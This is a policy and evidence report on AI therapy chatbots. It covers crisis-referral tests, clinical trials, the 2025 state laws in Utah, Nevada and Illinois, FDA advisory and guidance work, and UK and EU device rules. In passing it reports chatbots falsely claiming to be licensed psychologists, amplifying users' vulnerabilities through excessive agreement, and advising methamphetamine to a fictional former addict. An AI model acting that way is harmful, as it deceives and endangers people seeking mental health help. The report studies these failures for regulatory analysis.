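In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DistressBench, a test with less encouraging results. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the user's distress but failed to suggest help such as a suicide hotline in 35% of test conversations. The headline is wrong because the 35% refers to conversations, not chatbots. The problem was worst in longer conversations, where the models kept offering sympathy. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, also describes chatbots as good at noticing distress but unreliable at referring people to help.

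The Transluce and Scale AI results are compatible, because a model can have improved greatly since 2024 and still miss a third of referrals on a demanding test. The severity of the remaining failures is more disputed. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports on an audit of 810 conversations in which chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities. An audit's failure rate isn't the rate among customers, because invented users may be more extreme than real ones, or may reveal their distress more readily than a real person who is hiding it.

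A good audit result would let a company say that a specific version of its app referred simulated users to help in some percentage of crisis conversations, but it wouldn't support any claim about relieving depression. The company would also have to audit its own app, because the instructions and filters a therapy app adds might make the underlying model safer or less safe. Transluce needed special access from three AI developers to study how consumer apps differ from the models that outside testers usually reach.

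### Testing "clinically proven to reduce depression"

Many sellers have no trial to support this sentence. Only 16% of chatbot interventions based on large language models have been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy, according to a widely quoted figure that SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) traces to the opening of an April 2026 preprint. Suppose, though, that the example app's company has run a trial exactly like Therabot's. That trial fits the sentence best because its participants included people with diagnosed depression.

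The word "clinically" would be fair, because the researchers enrolled people with recognised disorders and measured their symptoms with standard questionnaires. Participants didn't have to visit a clinic, but few readers would take the word to imply that they did.

"Proven" would be too strong, because the company would have one trial from one team, with a waiting list for comparison. The FTC can accept a single good trial when the rest of the evidence agrees with it, but the pooled effect for similar products is small and may be zero. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review from October 2026, recommends larger randomised trials, preferably with active comparisons, before anyone makes claims about clinical benefit.

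The claim "to reduce" would be accurate in that users improved more than people who got nothing. It would be misleading if the company added "51%", because readers would credit the app with the whole reduction.

A claim to treat depression would be accurate for adults like those in the trial, but it would not extend to teenagers. The trial also would not support advertising treatment for eating disorders, because participants in that group were at high risk but did not yet have an established disorder.

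The sentence also doesn't say which version the company tested or that staff monitored the participants. A truthful version would sell fewer subscriptions, but it might read: "In a trial, adults with depression who used an earlier version of this app, with researchers monitoring their safety, improved more over eight weeks than people on a waiting list. We have not compared the app with therapy."

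The evidence is weaker for "eases anxiety with CBT techniques". Kai reduced anxiety relative to both comparison groups, but two of the three reviews found no significant effect. The "with CBT techniques" part is also doubtful in practice. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes research that rated chatbots' CBT sessions on a scale used for human therapists. The chatbots showed a lot of empathy but struggled to adapt specific techniques to the individual. This also counts against "your AI therapist", since much of a therapist's job is choosing the right technique for the person.

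### Scarce care and unmeasured harm

Researchers who are optimistic about therapy chatbots tend to cite the shortage of therapists. Dartmouth quotes Jacobson's estimate that the United States has one mental health provider for every 1,600 people with depression or anxiety. For someone who would otherwise get no help, a waiting list is the right comparison, and the objection that Therabot wasn't tested against therapy is much weaker. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes a more limited use that Heinz has in mind, in which a patient who already has a therapist uses the chatbot for exercises between sessions.

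The Mindsurf trial is the best evidence for this side. A common worry is that people who talk to a chatbot will stop seeking human help, and surveys can't settle whether they do. Angelucci and colleagues assigned access to the app at random and found that women with access were 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the previous month. They also estimate that the reduction in missed work days alone was worth about six times the app's cost.

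Other researchers worry about harms that the trials weren't designed to find. According to SmarterArticles, an August 2026 review of 119 papers by Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others listed 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots. The reviewers couldn't say how often hallucination, bias or excessive agreement occurs, or how much it affects users. According to Yesil, the trials in the meta-analysis of generative AI reported little about safety and seldom followed people for more than three months.

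Trials can also be too small to detect rare harms. If none of the 1,000 people using a chatbot in a trial experience a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 people in an app with a million users. Trials may also exclude the people most at risk, as Kai's did with students who had severe psychiatric disorders, while anyone can download an app.

I think a supervised chatbot is probably better than nothing for many adults with mild or moderate symptoms, but that does little to support the claims of a company selling an unsupervised one to everybody.

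## The first three state laws on AI therapy, 2025

Some states can fine a company for offering a therapy chatbot at all, however good the evidence for it. Utah, Nevada and Illinois passed the first state laws specifically on AI therapy in 2025, which took effect on 7 May, 1 July and 1 August respectively. Utah permits therapy chatbots but regulates them, while Nevada and Illinois ban them in wording so different that a product could be legal in one state and illegal in the other. Other states have since followed, and seven had bans by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

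### Utah's rules for mental health chatbots

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) regulates "mental health chatbots". A product meets the definition if it uses generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones people have with a therapist, and if the company presents it, or a reasonable person would see it, as able to provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition. The "reasonable person" test means a company can't avoid the rules through careful wording alone. The definition excludes products that only deliver scripted exercises, so it probably would have excluded the original Woebot.

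The chatbot must clearly tell users that it is AI and not human before they first use it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask.

The company may not sell or share users' health information or anything they type. There are exceptions for a health care provider if the user consents, for the user's health plan if the user asks, and for a contractor whose services the chatbot needs to work. Many apps run on another company's language model and so depend on the contractor exception, but that exception covers only health information. Read literally, the statute would let an app send the model's owner a message about panic attacks but not one about the weather. A court would be unlikely to enforce that reading.

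A chatbot may advertise during a conversation if it labels the ad and discloses any sponsorship. But the company can't use what people type to choose or tailor the ads, so mentioning insomnia shouldn't trigger an ad for sleeping pills. The chatbot may still recommend a particular licensed therapist.

### Utah's safety policy

A chatbot company in Utah may also face liability under the state's older licensing law. The Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* prohibits practising a licensed profession without a licence, or representing oneself as practising it. Liability in the licensing division's civil and administrative cases is generally strict, so the state need not prove intent or carelessness.

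Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) gives chatbot companies an affirmative defence to this charge, a set of facts that defeats liability if the company proves them. To qualify, the company must have filed a written safety policy with the state and been following all of it at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records of the underlying models, the training data, its privacy compliance, its data practices and its ongoing work on accuracy, reliability, fairness and safety.

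The policy has to state the chatbot's intended purposes, abilities and limitations. It also has to describe how the company:

- involves licensed mental health therapists in development and review
- develops and monitors the chatbot in line with clinical best practice
- tests, before release and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist
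- identifies foreseeable bad outcomes and harmful interactions
- lets users report harmful interactions
- assesses and responds to risks of harm to users or other people
- records what it has done to prevent or reduce those harms
- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm
- ensures regular, objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy
- gives users instructions for safe use
- makes sure users understand that they are talking to AI
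- makes sure users understand what the chatbot is for and what it can and can't do
- puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit
- prevents discriminatory treatment
- complies with federal health privacy and security rules, as if they applied to it, and with Utah's own rules on data, advertising and disclosure

The testing requirement is the hardest to meet. A company would need to know how often therapy with a human harms patients and then show that its chatbot harms them no more often. The published trials offer little help because they reported little about safety.

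Filing is voluntary. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026) requires a $400 fee and a signed certification that the product meets the legal definition of a mental health chatbot. The filing is classed as a public record, so the FDA could cite the certification as evidence of the product's intended use, and regulators in Nevada or Illinois as evidence that the product offers therapy. A company that sells nationwide might reasonably decide that the defence isn't worth the fee and the legal risk.

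The defence applies only to civil and administrative cases under the licensing law, so it does not protect against criminal charges, a false advertising case or a lawsuit from an injured user. It also does not excuse a breach of the chatbot rules on disclosure and data.

### Nevada's two bans

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans certain claims and also certain products. A company may not state or imply that its AI system can provide professional mental health care, or describe the system as a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist, doctor or any other common term for such a provider. The ban extends to avatars within a product, so it could apply to a therapist character on a companion platform.

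A company breaks this rule by making the claim itself, or by "knowingly" causing or programming the system to make it. The word "knowingly" helps a company whose model unexpectedly claims to have a licence. But if the company has seen complaints or logs showing that its characters regularly claim licences, Nevada could argue that the company knowingly causes further false claims by leaving those characters running. The company would answer that failing to prevent a statement is different from causing it, and the text could support either side.

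The ban on products applies to AI that a company has "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. The law defines this care as services that professionals typically provide to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness or emotional or behavioural disorders.

The phrase "specifically programmed" fits a language model awkwardly, because nobody writes its replies in advance. The best evidence that a model meets this description would probably be hidden instructions to act as a CBT therapist, or extra training on therapy sessions. Dartmouth developed Therabot with example dialogues between therapists and patients, so a company selling something similar in Nevada would very likely break the law, even if its advertising made only modest claims. A general-purpose model that had learned some CBT from ordinary text probably wouldn't count.

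Unlicensed practice was already illegal in Nevada, and the law firm WSGR pointed out that using AI creates no exception. AB 406 adds a civil penalty and a rule that applies to software regardless of whether a chatbot can "practise" psychology.

### Illinois and the word "improve"

Illinois forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. Because people without a disorder can also improve their mental health, this definition is broader than Nevada's, which requires a disorder. Read literally, the Illinois ban covers a stress-management app and perhaps a yoga class.

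A court might not read the Act so literally, because a literal reading of another definition would stop psychiatrists from giving psychotherapy. The list of licensed professionals who may conduct therapy ends with any other authorised professional "except for a physician", and psychiatrists are physicians. The legislature probably only meant to exempt physicians from the Act's limits on using AI.

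Illinois also restricts how licensed professionals use AI, so a company can't comply simply by hiring a therapist to supervise its chatbot. Professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions, or communicate therapeutically with clients. They may use it to draft a treatment plan if they review and approve the plan. Nevada is stricter, allowing clinicians to use AI only for administrative tasks such as scheduling and managing notes. Michael Heinz of the Therabot team has suggested that therapists have patients do exercises with a chatbot between sessions, which would probably break the law in both states.

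### The self-help exceptions

Both bans have an exception for self-help. Illinois exempts publicly available self-help materials and educational resources, as long as they don't "purport to offer" therapy. A product purports to offer therapy if it presents itself as offering it, whether or not it does. But the Act defines therapy to include any service meant to improve mental health. If the exception uses that definition, an app loses the exemption once it promises to improve users' mental health, and most self-help makes that promise.

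The alternative is to give "therapy" its everyday meaning here, so that an app loses the exception only if it presents itself as therapy or as a substitute for a therapist. Under this reading, the exception still has an effect. The reading also fits a promise by the bill's main sponsor, Representative Bob Morgan, in the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), that residents would keep "many helpful, therapeutic relaxation and calming apps". But courts usually give a defined term its defined meaning, and a sponsor's remark in a press release carries little weight against the text. A chatbot that answers each user individually also may not be a "material" or "resource", since it looks more like a service.

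Nevada's exception includes "products", so a chatbot can qualify if it is meant to give self-help advice and does not purport to offer professional care. However, the exception protects only advertisements and other statements about the product, not the act of offering it. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a CBT chatbot as self-help and still break the separate ban if it had specifically programmed the chatbot to treat panic disorder.

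### Chatbots that never mention therapy

Of the three states, Nevada poses the least legal risk for ChatGPT, as long as OpenAI doesn't present it as professional care and hasn't specifically programmed it to provide such care.

Whether the Illinois ban covers a general-purpose chatbot depends on whose purpose defines therapy. If therapy means a service the company provides to improve mental health, the ban does not cover the chatbot. If each conversation is judged separately, a chatbot that guides someone through exercises for depression is providing therapy, even if the company never advertised therapy. The first reading is more plausible, because the second would mean that Illinois banned much of what general-purpose chatbots do without saying so.

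Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association seems to read the Act in the first way. In Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy*, Wright said that bans like this one don't address people turning to ChatGPT and Character.AI for support. The companies behind those products say in the fine print that they aren't therapy.

Fine print protects a company less in Utah because of the "reasonable person" test. Many people use ChatGPT to manage anxiety, and it would be odd to call them all unreasonable for believing that it can help. OpenAI's best argument would be that the definition covers products for conversations like those with a therapist, and that most ChatGPT conversations are not like that. Even if that argument succeeds, a separate, weaker law requires a company using generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose that fact to anyone who clearly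 asks (Gluck, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, 2025). A Utah bill to regulate companion chatbots died in March 2026 (BillTrack50, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026).

### Penalties and enforcement

| | Utah | Nevada | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum per violation | $2,500 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Enforcer | Division of Consumer Protection | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
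| Procedure | Administrative fine or court case | Court case | Department hearing |

A Utah court can also order a company to give up the money it made from a violation and pay it to the people harmed. Illinois bases each penalty on the degree of harm and the circumstances. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, lists all three laws as in force in late October 2026 and finds nothing in any of them that would let an injured user sue.

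None of the three laws defines what counts as a single violation. If Illinois treated a company's whole advertising campaign as one violation, it could collect at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a large company. If it counted each user as a violation, a chatbot with 1,000 users in the state could cost its maker $10 million.

Neither Illinois nor Nevada appears to have announced a penalty against a chatbot company by early December 2026. The bans have still had some effect, since some companies have withdrawn their products from Illinois. In April 2026, Nevada's superintendent of schools issued guidance on a different part of the state's law, which forbids public schools to use AI for the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers (Wakefield (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Specialized Instructional Support Personnel*).

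### The example app in three states

The table assumes that the example app runs on generative AI and that no licensed professional conducts its sessions. It covers only the three new laws and Utah's licensing law, so a statement marked "legal" could still break advertising or device law.

| Statement | Utah | Nevada | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helps you feel calmer" | Legal | Legal | Probably legal, but "improve" leaves some doubt |
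| "Eases anxiety with CBT techniques" | Legal, but the chatbot rules apply | Risky, as it may imply treatment of a disorder | Probably illegal |
| "Clinically proven to reduce depression" | Legal, but the chatbot rules apply | Probably illegal, even if true | Illegal, even if true |
| "Your AI therapist" | Possible licensing violation, with a defence if the company filed a policy and followed it | Illegal | Illegal |
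| "I am a licensed psychologist" (in chat) | Possible licensing violation, with a defence that would be hard to prove | Illegal if the company knowingly caused it | Strong evidence that the app purports to offer therapy |

Under advertising law, a good clinical trial would help a company defend the claim "clinically proven to reduce depression." Under the Nevada and Illinois bans, the same trial would help the state's case, because it would be evidence that the app treats a mental illness.

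Utah's defence would be hard to use for the fifth statement because the company must show that it followed its own policy, including the part about making sure users know they are talking to AI. If the chatbot made the statement to someone who had just asked whether it was human, that would also break the disclosure rule.

Deleting the second, third and fourth statements would remove most of the risk from Nevada's ban on claims. It wouldn't reduce the risk from the ban on products if the company had built the app to treat anxiety disorders.

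### Access to care and professional incomes

The main objection to the bans is that they take help away from people who can't get a therapist, and that therapists benefit. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* makes the argument about lost help, citing the Therabot trial as a sign of what Nevadans could lose. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, also objects to how the bill passed. Several social workers testified for it at a hearing in May 2025, but no developers or scientists working on such products took part in the hearings. One senator warned that the technology could advance within six months, while legislators might not return to the subject for two years. A representative of the state's school boards suggested exempting products that a federal regulator had recognised, but the bill's sponsor considered the suggestion unfriendly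 and the committee left it out.

That exception would have addressed much of the objection with little loss of safety. Without it, Nevada would ban a therapy chatbot even after the FDA had reviewed the evidence and cleared it, unless federal law overrode the ban. But Reason overstates the law's reach when it says Nevada has banned almost all uses of the technology for behavioural health, because self-help products and general-purpose chatbots are still available.

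The professions have been open about their interest in these laws. The Illinois department's announcement lists protecting the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers among the law's benefits. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-NV) calls Nevada's law "a profession-led victory" in *AI regulation in Nevada*, and thanks members whose dues helped pay for the campaign and who helped draft the bill.

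Supporters reply that the danger to patients is real regardless of who points it out. Morgan told Marketplace that social workers had brought him "story after story" of bots giving bad and sometimes dangerous advice to people with problems such as addiction and psychosis. The Illinois department cites a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended a small dose of methamphetamine to a former addict. The addict was fictional, so the example shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often. The Nevada social workers add that therapy is "a professional relationship, not a product". Another Illinois legislator, Barbara Hernandez, compared the chatbots to someone who diagnoses stomach pain while pretending to have medical training (Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025)).

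Groups with no financial stake in therapists' incomes also support the law. The Consumer Federation of America, which had tested therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's platform, welcomed it in *Illinois Passes Commonsense Controls on Use of AI in Mental Health Care* (2025).

These replies justify banning false credentials and untested treatment. They are less convincing for someone who would otherwise get no care, since the Illinois Act includes no money for more therapists. Someone in Illinois who loses access to a specialised app can still use ChatGPT. That might serve them about as well, since one small trial found no clear advantage for a therapy chatbot over ChatGPT. But if clinicians reviewed the app's conversations for signs of danger, the ban could leave that person less safe. Wright, who falls between the two camps, told Marketplace that chatbots could help fill the gap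 in care if experts helped design them, humans monitored the conversations and a federal agency regulated them.

### The Illinois research exemption

In February 2026 Morgan proposed HB 5003, an exception to the Illinois ban that would have let academic medical centres provide AI-assisted therapy within approved research. The bill's opening findings support part of the access argument, stating that such research could expand "access to evidence-based treatment for underserved populations" (Illinois General Assembly).

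An ethics board would have had to approve each study under the exemption, and researchers would have had to test the system for safety beforehand and monitor it in real time. Participants would have needed access to licensed professionals who could step in. The centres would have had to report to the state every year, and the exemption would have expired on 1 January 2030.

The bill also required that the AI supplement the services of licensed professionals and never replace them. A trial designed like Therabot's, which compared the chatbot with a waiting list, would probably have failed that condition unless the participants were also seeing a professional. Researchers could therefore have studied whether a chatbot adds to the benefits of therapy, but not whether it helps people who have no therapist. Because the exemption excluded commercial services, a company whose chatbot did well in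 such a study still couldn't have sold it in Illinois.

A House committee was due to hear Illinois HB 5003 on 27 March 2026, but the hearing was cancelled, and the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee the same day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5003* (2026) showed no further progress in early April.

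## Device regulators and generative AI therapy since November 2025

Nevada's ban would apply even to a therapy chatbot that the FDA had authorised, but the FDA seems to have authorised none so far. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices on 29 September 2026. None of the 1,614 authorisations on the list, which was current to 4 September, was for a generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen's company sells a mental health app, but the result fits what FDA officials told their advisers in November 2025.

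The agency has authorised generative AI for other conditions. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, an app that people with diabetes talk to about adjusting their insulin. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan from the patient's doctor. A therapy chatbot is much harder to split this way, because the conversation is the treatment. Motivista, a prescription app that the FDA cleared in July 2026 for symptoms of schizophrenia, doesn't use conversational AI.

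### The November 2025 advisory meeting

On 6 November 2025 the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice isn't binding, about generative AI devices for mental health. The meeting covered products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said it would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). That left out general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

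The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical device that the committee discussed. It is a chatbot built on a large language model that mimics a conversation with a human therapist. A doctor prescribes it to an adult with major depression who has refused ordinary therapy, and the patient uses it alone at home. The FDA then asked about versions that needed less and less human involvement, and about younger patients.

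| Version | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescription only, for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, but needs good trials and close monitoring after sale |
| No prescription, for people already diagnosed | Only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use and a reliable check of the diagnosis |
| No prescription, and the device itself diagnoses and treats depression | Much riskier, because current AI can't reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity or detect suicidal thoughts |
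| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | The riskiest of all |
| For patients aged 21 or under | Needs much more evidence, and members were very uncomfortable with any use without a prescription |

The fourth version is fairly close to how people already use consumer apps. Someone who has felt sad for weeks but hasn't seen a doctor downloads a chatbot and starts talking to it. The main legal difference is that the hypothetical device's maker admits that it diagnoses and treats illness.

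The committee's advice on trials would rule out much of the evidence that companies now cite. Members wanted stronger comparisons than a waiting list, which was the comparison in the Therabot trial. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains why the agency usually expects a sham or active control: many people in mental health trials improve on a placebo. The committee also wanted:

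- participants who resemble real patients, with few exclusions
- measures of how well people function, as well as symptom scores
- a count of how often the device misses a safety problem
- testing that begins under a clinician's supervision
- for versions sold without a prescription, long trials run by independent investigators

To address suicide risk, members wanted a clinician to examine patients before prescribing the device and to agree a plan in case their symptoms got worse. They also suggested a one-tap button for reaching emergency help, which is easy to add but relies on the person in crisis to press it. Nicholas Jacobson told the committee that in the Therabot trial, software flagged possible crises and staff also reviewed every message.

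The label should state that the device is AI and not a human therapist, what it is for, who may prescribe it and how the maker showed that it works. It should also cover privacy, give crisis contacts and warn against overuse. Several committee members wanted the label to name the underlying model. One member, Tom Maddox, argued that reminders alone can't overcome people's tendency to trust a machine, and that regulators may need to limit what such systems are allowed to do.

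The committee wanted makers to monitor their devices after sale for declining performance, worsening symptoms, excessive use and any drift from the approved purpose. Omer Liran, another member, wanted the FDA to look for isolation, fewer friendships and AI-triggered psychosis, Law360 reported.

Speakers from outside the committee disagreed about wellness products. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, argued that the FDA's existing policy already dealt with the main risks and that generative wellness products could stay low-risk under it. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, replied in effect that the category was flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman has the better argument about safety, since a company can't know in advance which of its users will become suicidal. But if every chatbot that discusses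 stress were regulated as a medical device, a lot of ordinary software would be removed from sale, and the statutory exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software limits how far the FDA could go without Congress.

### The January 2026 guidance

In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents, but neither changed much for therapy chatbots. The changes to the general wellness policy mostly concerned wearables and left the basic rule for apps the same. The agency accepted that a watch or ring could estimate a measure such as blood pressure and still be a wellness product, if it used non-invasive sensors and its maker sold it only for wellness.

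The other document was about clinical decision support, software that helps a health professional decide what to do. Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device in 2016, provided that the professional can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. The FDA had previously expected such software to offer several options. In the revision, it said it would not enforce the device rules merely because the software offered one recommendation, if only one was clinically appropriate. The change might benefit a tool that suggests a treatment plan to a psychologist, but a chatbot that talks to the patient can't use the exclusion.

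### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices, with 26 questions for the public. The paper ranks what a device does by how independently the device acts and by how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong answer. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the paper's four levels of independence: giving non-directive information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone.

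Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) includes some of the FDA's examples. Software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while software that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though it only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without a doctor ranks below starting emergency stroke treatment without one.

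A therapy chatbot could move across much of this grid in one conversation. It gives information when it explains what a panic attack is, and directs action when it tells the user to spend ten minutes in a crowded shop, as a CBT exercise might. If the user then mentions suicide, a wrong answer could be fatal. The FDA would judge the conversation as it realistically develops, and an instruction would still count as one if the chatbot added "talk to your doctor". The agency might also treat products for patients as riskier than those for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

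The paper proposes testing devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors. A company would first run its finished product through a large set of simulated cases. These might check whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose when users try to manipulate it, and remains reliable in long conversations. Sending everyone to hospital would count as a failure, as would missing somebody who needed to go. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods:

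- running the device on past patients' records
- running it alongside real care with its answers hidden
- having trained actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases
- conducting a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

The FDA suggests that some devices might not need a prospective study. The cheaper methods, which use hidden replies or actors, could show whether a therapy chatbot responds safely and sensibly, but not whether it relieves depression, because neither method treats anyone who has depression.

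The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would address some of the complaints from Woebot's founder. Innolitics, which sells regulatory consulting to device makers, argues that a premarket study tests only one version of a model and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. But Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had argued at the November meeting that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this sort of trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

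The trade is more attractive for safety than for effectiveness. Monitoring thousands of users can reveal rare dangerous replies, but without a comparison group it can't show that the chatbot relieves depression.

The FDA could approve some post-sale updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. This works best when a company can describe the change. In *FDA Perspective*, a presentation to the November meeting, Guerrieri (2025) asked how specific such a plan could be for generative AI. An app maker that rents its language model may not know what the next version will do, so the discussion paper also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential technical information, which app makers could cite in their applications.

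The FDA's discussion paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. This is the biggest omission for a company deciding how to sell a chatbot. The FDA's paper isn't guidance, even in draft, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later.

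The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales in principle but asks the FDA to refine them and to leave out software that isn't legally a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, wants manufacturers to be accountable for their products. The group also supports advance approval of planned changes and joint federal and state "sandboxes", in which companies could test products under relaxed rules. MedTech Dive reports that patient groups have asked for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health.

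### Reaching patients before authorisation

While it considers these questions, the FDA is letting a few companies treat patients with unauthorised devices through a pilot programme called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). The pilot works with ACCESS, a payment model in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a participating company can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale. The device must be for use with clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, and eligible conditions include depression and anxiety. The agency expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of care.

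The FDA had chosen four companies for the pilot by 21 August 2026, two of them in mental health. Limbic, based in London, offers Unpacked, in which an AI voice agent delivers CBT in 20-minute telephone calls overseen by a clinician. SonderMind offers an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who are also having therapy or taking medication. People with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or PTSD are not supposed to use it. The pilot is open only to manufacturers based in the United States. A US company qualifies if it has a federal tax number and keeps its records at a registered US site, so Limbic presumably takes part through such a company.

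Unpacked is similar to the committee's hypothetical device, with the important difference that a clinician oversees it. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the chosen devices for these uses, so Unpacked's selection is not a finding that it works. As with breakthrough designation, an advertisement that implied otherwise would be deceptive.

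The permission also covers only care under the Medicare model. A participant that sold the same treatment directly to the public would need authorisation, and the FDA expects participants to apply for it eventually, using data from the pilot. The pilot may not protect a company from state law either. Illinois doesn't let licensed professionals use AI to communicate therapeutically with clients, and the FDA's decision not to enforce its own rules would probably not override that ban.

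### The United Kingdom

In Britain, too, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker intends. Under the February 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose, such as treating depression, and does enough to achieve that purpose. A chatbot that composes individual treatment from what the user types would very likely qualify if the company sold it to treat a disorder, while an app that just displays a self-help leaflet usually would not.

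Under the MHRA's software guidance, a company can't avoid the device rules by writing "this is not a medical device" if it makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. The FTC treats disclaimers in much the same way.

Medical devices face lighter requirements in Britain than in the United States. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, much therapy software falls into Class I, the lowest-risk class. The maker registers the product and declares that it meets the requirements, including having clinical evidence, and no outside body has to agree before sale. Software that diagnoses can be in a higher class and need independent assessment. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into the higher classes. Until it does, a British company could lawfully start selling a depression chatbot on evidence that no regulator had examined.

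### The EU device regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software intended to diagnose, prevent, treat or alleviate a disease. The maker's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation determine a product's intended purpose. The American test is broader because regulators can also consider the product's design and uses the company knows about. Under the EU regulation's preamble, general-purpose software and software for lifestyle and wellbeing are not medical devices, so ChatGPT is easier to exclude in Europe than under a literal reading of the FDA's rule.

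Once software counts as a device, though, the EU is often stricter. Rule 11 puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or above. The software is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Other software is in Class I unless another rule applies. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess products in Class IIa or above before they are sold.

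Rule 11 fits a therapy chatbot imperfectly because it covers software that provides information for decisions, and therapy is more than that. A company might argue that its product only delivers exercises and belongs in Class I. But a chatbot that advises users whether to seek treatment would have difficulty avoiding Class IIa. If it might fail to recognize that a user is suicidal, a regulator could argue for Class III.

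Rule 22 could also place a therapy chatbot in Class III, which faces Europe's most demanding review. The rule covers therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The EU's guidance on software gives the example of cognitive therapy software that adapts its treatment of depression to diagnostic feedback. Many chatbot developers would see this as an obvious feature to build. The FDA, by contrast, has treated comparable fixed apps as moderate-risk.

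Article 7 of the regulation also forbids misleading advertising claims about a device's purpose, safety or performance, including suggestions of uses outside the maker's declared purpose. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, including how it classifies software.

### Consumer protection and product liability in Europe

Wellness apps that fall outside the device rules still have to comply with the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It forbids misleading claims likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, including claims about the results to expect from a product and the results of tests on it. If a company aims its marketing at an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of mental infirmity, age or credulity, the standard is how an average member of that group would react. Some practices,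 such as falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness, are illegal in all circumstances.

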